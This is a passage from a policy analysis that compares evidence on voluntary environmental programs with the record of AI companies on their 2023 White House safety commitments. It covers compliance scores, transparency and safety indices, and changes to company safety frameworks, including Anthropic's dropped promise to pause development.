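These two studies isolate the effect of certification better than a comparison of different programs could, because they cover the same program with and without it. But they can't separate that effect from the effects of anything else that changed for members around 2005. Members may also have started preparing early, since King and Lenox reported that the program was already moving toward outside verification when they wrote. Any improvements members made in preparation before 2005 would count toward the "before" period and make certification look less effective than it was.

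A real effect can also be too small to detect, especially when the events being counted are rare. Suppose 500 certified plants would have a total of 20 accidents a year without certification, and certification prevents a fifth of them. The count would fall to 16, but chance alone often moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five. Researchers would need many years of data to be confident that certification had helped.

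If certification really did little, the codes may be the reason. An inspector can confirm that a company has the required procedures even if its emissions never fall. Outside audits under the 2026 Accord could have the same problem. A developer might pass by running every test in its plan, even if the plan left out the most important dangers.

Certification may also need a penalty behind it. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance, but that effective ones also rely on pressure from campaign groups or a threat of government regulation. King and Lenox give the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. It has twice given the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator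 ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had relatively few companies to oversee, and regulation limited competition between them. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete hard, and no US regulator has similar powers over them.

### The threat of a rule

The effects of membership and regulatory threat can be compared within one industry in the EPA's Strategic Goals Program. The program covered metal finishers, mostly small firms that plate or coat metal parts. In 1995 the EPA proposed new limits on wastewater from metal products factories, including these firms. It launched the voluntary program with several trade associations at the end of 1997, and in 2001 it proposed a stricter version of those limits.

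Members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, such as halving their water use and cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90%. In return they got free environmental audits, technical advice, interns to help with the paperwork, and a way to compare their results with other members'. About 550 plants had joined by the time the program ended in 2002. The following year the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule because its analysis showed that half of the shops doing this work for other firms would otherwise close.

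*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 65 members with 134 non-members. Members' average air emissions fell by 7% between 1995 and 2003, while non-members' fell by 56%. A few very large polluters account for much of that difference, so the study adjusted for each plant's starting emissions, size, inspections and other characteristics. It also allowed for the fact that plants planning to cut pollution may have been more likely to join. After these adjustments, members cut emissions somewhat more than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant.

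Brouhle and colleagues measured the threat of regulation by the share of each plant's air emissions that came from chemicals the proposed rule would cover. Plants where this share fell also tended to cut their total emissions, whether or not they were members. The researchers take this as evidence that plants were trying to avoid the rule or prepare for it.

Suppose a plant releases 100 pounds of chemicals, including 40 pounds of threatened ones. If it cuts 20 pounds of the threatened chemicals, their share falls from 40% to 25% of the remaining 80 pounds. If it cuts 20 pounds of other chemicals instead, the threatened share rises to 50%. The study's result therefore means that plants mainly cut the threatened chemicals. Fear of the rule would explain this, but so would those chemicals becoming easier to replace.

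The timing gives the threat explanation some support. In the program's early years, members cut their emissions no more than other plants and perhaps less. They cut more than others between 1999–2000 and 2002–03, the period in which the EPA proposed the stricter rule. Members may have wanted to show that the rule was unnecessary. But the EPA's technical advice may also have taken a few years to reduce emissions, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

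The best predictor of joining the program was membership in the industry's national trade association, which raised the probability by 38 percentage points. But in most versions of the analysis, the association's members cut their emissions less than other plants did. The association had helped create the program and urged its members to join, so some may have signed up out of loyalty or convenience.

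Metal finishers lost both the voluntary program and the threat of regulation within about a year, but the study's data end in 2003, too early to show whether their emissions rose again. If the threat influenced them more than the program did, the AI companies lost the more important influence in 2025, when federal rules became less likely.

### Data that members don't control

Members of a program can look successful if they choose which results to report. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy set up a registry where companies could voluntarily report their greenhouse gas emissions and reductions. Kim and Lyon (2011) studied selective reporting to this registry and, according to the literature review in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that participants' emissions rose while non-participants' fell. The registry had no reports from non-participants, so someone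 relying on it alone could not have made this comparison.

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, in *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, checked the same registry against confidential census data on manufacturing plants' spending on fuel and electricity. They also examined Climate Wise, an EPA program that gave companies technical help and public recognition for cutting emissions. In the census data, the effect of each program on energy spending appeared to be no more than 10%, and was probably less than 5%. The sponsoring agencies had reported relatively large reductions.

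The registry's participants spent about 4–8% less on electricity than similar plants, and this lasted at least three years. Climate Wise members spent slightly more for a time. Morgenstern and colleagues doubt that this increase means much and conclude that the program's effect on emissions was negligible at most. Most registry participants also belonged to other government programs and did not have to disclose which ones, so the registry participants' savings may have come from a program the researchers could not identify.

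These results seem to conflict with Kim and Lyon's, but Morgenstern and colleagues looked only at manufacturers and measured energy spending, whereas the registry was also open to other kinds of organization. Both groups of researchers needed information from outside the programs' own success reports.

Independent data clearly help outsiders detect broken promises. There is less evidence that such data make companies keep their promises, because researchers usually can't study programs that lack them. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The voluntary programs with the least information may therefore perform worse than the ones researchers have studied.

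### Precise targets

A precise target makes failure easier to see, but it may not require any extra effort. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007) gives the example of German industry, which pledged to cut its energy consumption by 20% by 2005. That required cuts of 1.3% a year. The industry had already cut consumption by 2.3% a year between 1970 and 1993, so it could have kept its pledge even if progress had slowed considerably.

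The Strategic Goals Program had unusually precise targets, but membership made little difference overall. Members measured their progress from 1992, so, as in 33/50, they could count cuts they had made before the program began.

In September 2007, Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's biggest polluters to join its Tox-Minus Initiative and choose their own five-year goals. It gave them a month to reply, and 44 joined, along with nine other plants. Some promised a percentage reduction, while others promised to change a process without saying how much pollution this would prevent. The plants with percentage goals seem to have made larger cuts. But the study included only 27 of them, and plants that already expected large cuts may have been more willing to commit to a percentage.

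### Attention from the regulator

Tox-Minus is also one of the few programs where researchers could study joining separately from being invited. They compared participants with non-participants that had similar emissions, inspections and types of business before the program. In their preferred analysis, being invited was associated with an extra cut of about 700,000 pounds a year in a plant's air emissions, even if the plant declined to join. The difference disappeared when they measured emissions in proportional terms.

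The researchers suggest that invited plants saw the letter as a warning and focused on the number of pounds they had to report. A simpler possible explanation is that the agency had invited its biggest polluters, and the same percentage decline removes more pounds from a big plant than from a small one. If a recession cuts emissions by 30% at a plant releasing a million pounds and at one releasing 100,000, the larger plant will cut 270,000 pounds more, even if the letter had no effect. The study period included the 2008–09 recession, so the invitation may have had little effect.

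Participants did cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, by more than non-participants did, both in pounds and proportionally, though the proportional difference is only weakly significant. These larger cuts suggest that a voluntary program may work better when members already face legal pressure over the same conduct.

All 53 participants submitted progress reports for the first year, but only 42 did for the second, even though the agency was still running the program and publicizing its successes. If a fifth of participants can stop reporting while the sponsor is active, regular reporting is likely to be among the first things to decline when a sponsor withdraws.

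### Strict admission or many members

A sponsor that admits every company risks giving credit to those that do nothing, but strict conditions keep companies away. Coglianese and Nash illustrate this trade-off with three EPA programs.

| Program | What joining required | Main reward | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A short letter | A certificate | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track | A 22-page application, an environmental management system that someone independent had assessed, and a good legal record | Recognition, fewer routine inspections and some relaxed rules | About 550 |
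| Project XL | An agreement with the EPA after consulting the state, local people and environmental groups | Exemptions from particular rules | About 50 |

The rewards rose with the demands, but not by enough to attract more members. An agreement under Project XL took 26 months on average, and in a study of 11 early projects the process cost companies about $350,000 each. The benefits could be large. Intel's agreement spared one of its factories 30 to 50 permit reviews a year, which may have saved the company millions of dollars. Few others thought it worth the trouble. (The membership figures are only roughly comparable, since 33/50 counted companies and the other two counted individual sites or projects.)

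Coglianese and Nash then scored 29 EPA programs on how hard they were to join and how much they offered. Programs with greater rewards again had stricter admission, and those with stricter admission had fewer members. Coglianese and Nash attribute the stricter admission to political risk. If the EPA gives a company special treatment and the company then causes a serious accident, the agency faces embarrassment and perhaps hearings in Congress, so it checks applicants more carefully.

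These figures measure membership rather than conduct, so they don't show which kind of program achieves more. Suppose all companies start with similar amounts of pollution. An easy program that gets 1,300 members to cut theirs by 2% would reduce total pollution more than a strict one that gets 50 members to cut theirs by 40%. Strict programs also tend to admit companies that were already doing well, so their members' good results may owe little to the program. This may have been true of Performance Track.

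The choice may be less difficult in AI because a few companies build the most capable models. A strict program that included all of them would cover much of the danger, though it could be weakened if even one refused to join.

### Investments that last and bodies that stay

One-time investments can outlast a program, as the treatment equipment did in 33/50. Green Lights, another EPA program, encouraged companies to install efficient lighting. One study found that the program substantially reduced carbon emissions, although government auditors concluded that some companies would have replaced their lights anyway.

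Climate Wise asked for broader energy savings and achieved much less. Morgenstern and colleagues point out that companies had been looking for ways to save energy long before the government asked, because energy costs money.

A body other than the government sponsor can keep a program going, as the successors to Performance Track did, but this does not necessarily make members behave better. Responsible Care had the backing of a permanent, well-funded trade association, yet its members did not reduce their emissions faster than other chemical companies. The association also had an interest in protecting its members' reputations, which it could do by changing public opinion.

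### Features that come bundled

Programs usually adopt several features at once, which makes the effect of any one hard to identify. ISO 14001, a private international standard for environmental management, requires both a management system and outside audits. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits deter companies from breaking the law on purpose, while the management system helps those that break it through ignorance. If members of such a program obey the law more often, either part could be responsible. Responsible Care is unusual because it added certification 15 years after the rest of the program.

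Comparing programs doesn't solve the problem, because there are so few. The literature review in the Tox-Minus study covers about eight national programs with measured results, and those results vary widely. Green Lights improved energy efficiency. Ski resorts in Sustainable Slopes did no better than other resorts in the program's first five years, and electric utilities in the Department of Energy's Climate Challenge may have done worse than those outside it. Six yes-or-no design features can combine in 64 ways, so eight programs can't show which feature explains the different results, even if the industries were all alike.

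Studies also have to account for companies that would have improved anyway. One way is to compare places, which avoids comparing companies that chose to join with those that didn't. According to the same review, Bui and Kapon (2012) found that state programs to prevent pollution reduced the average plant's toxic releases by 10–15% a year compared with plants in states without such programs. However, states that set up programs may also have had stricter regulators or more concerned voters.

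The table applies this evidence to the two AI programs. It covers only what the programs provide, apart from the general legal powers in the last row. The Accord's clearest addition is an outside auditor, but there is little evidence that outside checks alone improve performance.

| Feature | Strength of evidence | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise target | Weak for improving conduct, because a precise target can be easy to meet | In part. Publishing a report with each significant model is fairly precise, but many other promises are vague | In part. There are dates for creating teams and controls, but no measurable level of safety |
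| Compulsory outside data | Strong for detecting broken promises, limited for preventing them | No | No. The task force has told companies to report incidents, but the program is voluntary |
| Third-party certification | Weak. Two studies of one program found no measurable benefit | No | In part. Companies are to hire outside auditors, who have no deadline for finishing their work |
| One-time investment | Moderate. Plants tend to keep equipment they have installed | In part. Marking tools and some security measures qualify, but testing does not | In part. A company sets up its safety team once but has to keep paying for it |
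| Custodian other than the sponsor | Moderate for keeping a program alive, weak for improving conduct | In part. The Frontier Model Forum includes only some signatories and does not enforce the promises | No. Companies agreed to meet regularly, but the body that follows up is a government task force |
| Legal fallback | Moderate. Companies seem to respond to threatened rules, but studies struggle to isolate the effect | In part. The FTC can act against deceptive promises, but the expected federal rules never came | In part. The FTC has the same power, and the text only says that a law "may make sense" over time |

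## Scores based on what AI companies publish

The 2023 commitments have no equivalent of the TRI, so anyone checking them has to start with what the companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories this way. Their evidence ends on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the government withdrew, so it shows only how companies behaved while they had a sponsor. Two broader indices scored some of the same companies in 2025 and 2026, but their questions only partly match the pledges.

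### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase copied from the White House text. They split some commitments into two indicators and others into as many as seven. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Scoring sixteen companies on every indicator took 480 judgments.

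The researchers used only what companies had published, such as blog posts, research papers and safety policies. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score. After searching by hand, they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything they had missed. If a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

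Two of the researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had tossed coins. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, which don't define, for example, what counts as protecting children. The team gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

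### What the companies scored

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. The other ten companies scored 53% or less, and Apple came last with four points (13%). The average was 53.3% in the published paper's results, though its abstract gives 54%.

The table shows the average for each commitment. Most of these figures come from the detailed scores in the longer version of the paper.

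| Commitment | Average | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that make no AI pictures or sound got full marks automatically |
| Public reports | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
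| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies showed that their own staff do it, and two covered every danger on the list |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Bounties for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
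| Protection of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Palantir scored zero for model weights in the text of the paper, but received full marks in a table in Wang and colleagues' longer version. If the table is right, the average for model weights is 23% and ten companies scored zero. The overall average would change by less than one point.

The average for marking content is high partly because of how it was scored. A company that makes no AI pictures or sound gets four points for a promise that doesn't apply to it, which is as many as Apple got in total. The eight companies that do make AI pictures or sound averaged 84%. That is still the highest average for any commitment, which fits the idea that companies keep promises that mainly require building a tool once.

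The results for public reports fit the customer theory. Every company reported what its model can do, which is also advertising, but eleven got no point for reporting how the model did in safety tests, which may put customers off.

Some points depended on the government. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. OpenAI and Anthropic got another because they had agreed to let the institute test their models. If the government had closed the institute, companies could have lost these points without changing their conduct.

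Eight of the companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues didn't always accept these accounts. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bounty program but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

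### Early signatories and forum members

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The researchers doubt that extra time explains the gap between the first two groups, because both had more than 15 months to publish something. They think the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

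Scores divide the companies even more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum has published technical reports partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments, so it may have helped raise their scores somewhat.

The two patterns are hard to tell apart because all six forum members also signed in July 2023. The only July signatory outside the forum was Inflection, which scored 37%, below the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't suggest that signing early led to better conduct. The forum's members also include the leading developers of powerful models, which might have scored well without the forum or the pledges because they have more tests to run and more staff to write about them.

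### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise or kept it without telling anyone. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven commitments and still scored zero on all of them.

This matters most for model weights. Describing how a company guards its weights could help thieves, and some signatories mostly don't build their own models. But each of the three points on weight security went to at least one company, so Wang and colleagues argue that others could probably reveal more without harm. A zero for public reports is closer to a broken promise, though even that pledge didn't cover every model.

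A point doesn't prove good conduct either. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But in July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the *Post*, "We basically failed at the process." The scoring rules excluded news reports, so the *Post*'s report could not affect OpenAI's score.

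The two sources also differ on bounties. According to Transformer, OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, but OpenAI had full marks for bounties by the end of the year. OpenAI may have improved the program in between, or the scoring may have been more lenient. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that even a program with many exclusions "arguably complies".

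These failings occurred while the White House was still promoting the pledges, so a low score in 2026 would mean little without the company's 2024 score for comparison.

### If someone repeated the scoring

Nobody seems to have scored the companies again with the same 30 questions, so the October 2025 paper provides only a baseline for measuring persistence. Someone could repeat the scoring, because the researchers released their search scripts, their sources and a reason for every score.

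Any use of these scores would have to allow for mistakes. Each company is judged on 30 indicators, each worth 3.3 points on the 100-point scale. If each judgment has a 5% chance of being wrong, and mistakes are independent, then on average 1.5 of the 30 judgments will be wrong, and the chance that all 30 are right is only about 21%. Some mistakes raise the score and others lower it, so they partly cancel out. If both kinds are equally likely, a company's score will typically be off by about 4 points.

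Suppose a company falls from 70% in the first round to 63% in the second, a loss of two indicators. Both scores contain mistakes, so the difference between them will typically be off by about 6 points even if the company hasn't changed. The fall could easily be due to chance. A loss of four indicators, or 13 points, would be much harder to explain that way. The change in the average for all sixteen companies would typically be off by only about 1.4 points, so a second round would give better evidence about the group than about any one company.

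The 5% is invented and may be too low. If every question had a right answer and the two scorers made mistakes independently, their rate of disagreement would imply that each was wrong about 14% of the time before the team's discussion. The discussion probably corrected many of these mistakes, but it's impossible to know how many.

A new team might also read the vague promises more strictly than the first team did. That would lower most companies' scores, and averaging across companies would not remove the error. The safest method would be for the new team to rescore the 2024 documents alongside the new ones.

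### Promises that are easier to check

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the difficulties they had:

1. Commitments should be precise. Each should state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.
2. They should fit the company. A firm that builds models, a firm that supplies data and a firm that sells applications should not all make the same promises.
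3. They should let the public check them. Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing on what they had done about each promise, and whether they had changed anything because of it.

Under the last part of the third recommendation, companies would state what they would have done without the pledge, which outsiders usually have to estimate. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate its effect, but a specific claim made at the time is easier to test than a guess made years later. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and what it had done about each.

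Wang and colleagues see a better design in another program from the same White House. In September 2024, the White House announced voluntary commitments from AI developers and data providers to combat image-based sexual abuse, including the use of AI to create and spread such images. The commitments vary by company. Meta and Microsoft, for example, took on different obligations because they run different platforms on which people can share the images. Wang and colleagues credit the program with following some of their recommendations, and their example concerns the second recommendation. With commitments that vary this way, a scorer would have less need to give companies credit for promises that don't apply to them, but the promises would still be hard to check if companies didn't have to report on them.

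### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers three times on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Wang and colleagues modeled their method on the index, and two of them also worked on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Method |
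|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same questions, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New and stricter questions, and researchers collected the information for six of the companies |

The average fell by 17 points between an edition published before the government's withdrawal and one published after it. The change of questions alone could explain much of the fall, so it may not mean that companies became more secretive after the sponsor withdrew. The list of companies also changed. The 2025 edition added four, including xAI and the image company Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14.

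The way the researchers collected information also affected the scores. In 2024, companies could include new facts in the reports they submitted, and each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of that year's improvement therefore came from companies responding to the researchers' requests. In 2025, only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic was among the companies that submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Reluctance to take part is a sign of declining openness, though the companies never promised the White House that they would submit these reports.

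Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, which gives a fairer comparison. Six of them had signed the 2023 White House commitments. Of these, Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29, while IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history. Among the three that had not signed, the French company Mistral fell by 37 points, AI21 Labs fell by less than 10 and Writer rose. Most companies in both groups became less open by this measure, and the largest fall was at a non-signatory. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that losing the sponsor caused the decline.

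Stricter questions alone would not explain why Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost 2, unless the new questions happened to suit Amazon much better. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company can lose many points on the index without breaking its 2023 White House pledges, because much of the index covers other matters, such as training data, computing power and a model's effect on the economy. Companies disclosed the least about these. They tended to disclose more about their tests of capabilities and risks, which they had promised to report, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

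The scores again suggest that a company's type of customer matters. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, scored much higher than those that sell to consumers or to both. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, the index itself provides some of the public pressure that a sponsor might otherwise provide, but only enough to keep companies from scoring very low.

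Public scores can also fall because companies are sharing information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organizations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure. A company that reports a danger to a government agency but omits it from its public report may be keeping its promise to share information but not its promise to publish it.

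### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

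Only four of the nine companies signed the 2023 commitments. The table shows those four companies' grades beside the change in their transparency scores. The 2024 grades come from a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

| Company | Transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, 2024 | Safety grade, December 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
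|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety grades) | −6 | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | −29 | F | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | D+ or lower | C+ | C |

All four companies had better safety grades in 2026 than in 2024, even though their transparency scores had fallen. Meta's transparency score halved while its safety grade rose from an F to a D+. Both results can be right, because a company can publish a fuller safety framework while revealing less about how it built its model. The experts may also have had more information. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that companies initially had little or no interest in the institute's survey, according to its chair, Max Tegmark. By 2026 five of the nine companies were answering it, including all four in the table.

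Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its July 2026 score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. If five experts had graded each area, one of them raising OpenAI's grade in one area by a single step, such as from C to C+, would have added 0.01 to its overall score. Two such changes would have been enough for a C+.

The method also changed slightly between the last two editions. The institute kept 35 indicators, added one on safety incidents and another on military use, and added an expert to the panel. Neither new indicator corresponds to a 2023 promise, but both could lower a company's grade. The panel criticized Anthropic for its military work, for example.

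Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. These objections apply more to how high or low the grades are than to how they change over time, since a panel that is equally strict in each edition can still detect a trend.

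The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Those promises were not part of the 2023 commitments, but they came from some of the companies with the best scores. A company can evidently keep its grade while withdrawing one of its most demanding promises.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Companies reveal so little about how well they protect their model weights that the institute doesn't try to assess it, so its index can't be used to track the commitment that scored lowest in 2024.

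The latest editions of the two indices together cover only six of the sixteen signatories. Neither scores Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI or Stability AI. All of these except Microsoft scored 50% or less in 2024, so the indices leave out most of the companies with the weakest public record of keeping their pledges.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

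In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced another set of voluntary commitments. Companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks. This is easier to check than most of the White House pledges because anyone can see whether the document exists. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists sixteen signatories. Nine had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

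The AI Safety Index covers seven of these sixteen companies. By June 2026, two years after making the pledge, five of the seven had clearly kept its basic promise by publishing frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Z.ai had not published one, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The rate among the other nine companies could be quite different, because the index concentrates on companies with the most capable models.

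The count also doesn't measure quality. xAI had published a framework but got a D in that part of the index, and the experts found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Even the better frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

The Seoul record is weak evidence about what happens when a sponsor leaves, because neither sponsoring government had cancelled the program when the United States changed its policy. By 7 February 2025, the British government had even added more organizations to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe also gave companies another reason to publish and update their frameworks in 2026.

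## What AI companies have changed since January 2025

None of the sixteen signatories appears to have publicly renounced the 2023 commitments since the government withdrew. The leading developers still test their models, protect their model weights and publish safety reports. They have weakened their promises about future models more than their current practices, especially their promises to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous.

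The table summarizes the record. It mostly reflects OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish dated versions of their policies.

| Commitment | Record since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Continues, but both companies removed some dangers from their main safety frameworks |
| Sharing information | Testing with the US government continues. Anthropic dropped a promise to notify the government about more dangerous models |
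| Protecting model weights | Security has become stricter, but Anthropic promises less about future security |
| Rewarding bug reports | Continues at Anthropic |
| Marking AI-generated content | Little sign of change |
| Public reports | Continue, and Anthropic has added a new kind, but several companies published reports late |
| Research on risks to society | Has grown at Anthropic |

### A deleted web page

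*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, March 2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honor the commitments.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's safety framework, stated that the policy "helps satisfy" the White House commitments. That line no longer appears in the July 2026 version. Its deletion is weak evidence that Anthropic changed its mind about the White House pledges in particular, because the same sentence also cited the Seoul commitments, whose sponsors had not withdrawn, and Anthropic removed it while rewriting the whole document. Anthropic's July 2026 account of its voluntary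 commitments still cited another Biden-era program, the 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse.

### Which dangers companies still track

OpenAI and Anthropic have each downgraded or removed some of the dangers listed in the 2023 commitment on testing. OpenAI's main policy on such risks is its Preparedness Framework. The company revised it in April 2025, for the first time since introducing it in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

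OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of ability that the company now tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved self-copying, nuclear risks and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, and removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI gave reasons for these changes. It wrote in the framework that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and material that is hard to get, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It did not yet understand well enough how self-copying would lead to severe harm, and it thought persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. These arguments about risk may be sincere, but the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes because it was incomplete.

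Anthropic made a similar cut in February 2026. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer mentions radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic didn't explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe.

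However, two months earlier Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet new legal requirements. It covers every danger in the table.

| Danger | OpenAI's voluntary framework, April 2025 | Anthropic's voluntary framework, February 2026 | Anthropic's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered | Covered |
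| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Research only | Removed | Covered |
| Hacking | Tracked | Removed | Covered |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Never included | Covered |

OpenAI did much the same. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document published in May 2026, has a section on harmful manipulation, 13 months after the company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. A danger can therefore disappear from a company's voluntary policy while the company continues to assess it under another document. New law is the best explanation for the topic's return. The sponsor's withdrawal doesn't explain the removal very well, since persuasion wasn't among the dangers the White House had listed.

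The frameworks show less about how thorough the tests are. According to The Decoder, OpenAI revised its framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But the *Washington Post* had described similarly rushed safety testing of GPT-4o in 2024, before the sponsor withdrew. Competition to release models quickly is a better explanation for the rushing in both cases than the change of government.

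The 2023 commitments also call for outside testing, but OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation of dangerous abilities only if the company decides that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, found the new framework better organized than the old one but not much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

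### Anthropic's promise to pause

The largest change to any of the frameworks was to a promise that was never part of the White House commitments. In 2023 Anthropic published what it called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, if a model still in training became as capable as one that required a higher security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had met that standard.

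Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This is roughly a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose use in research would double the pace of AI progress.

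- Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

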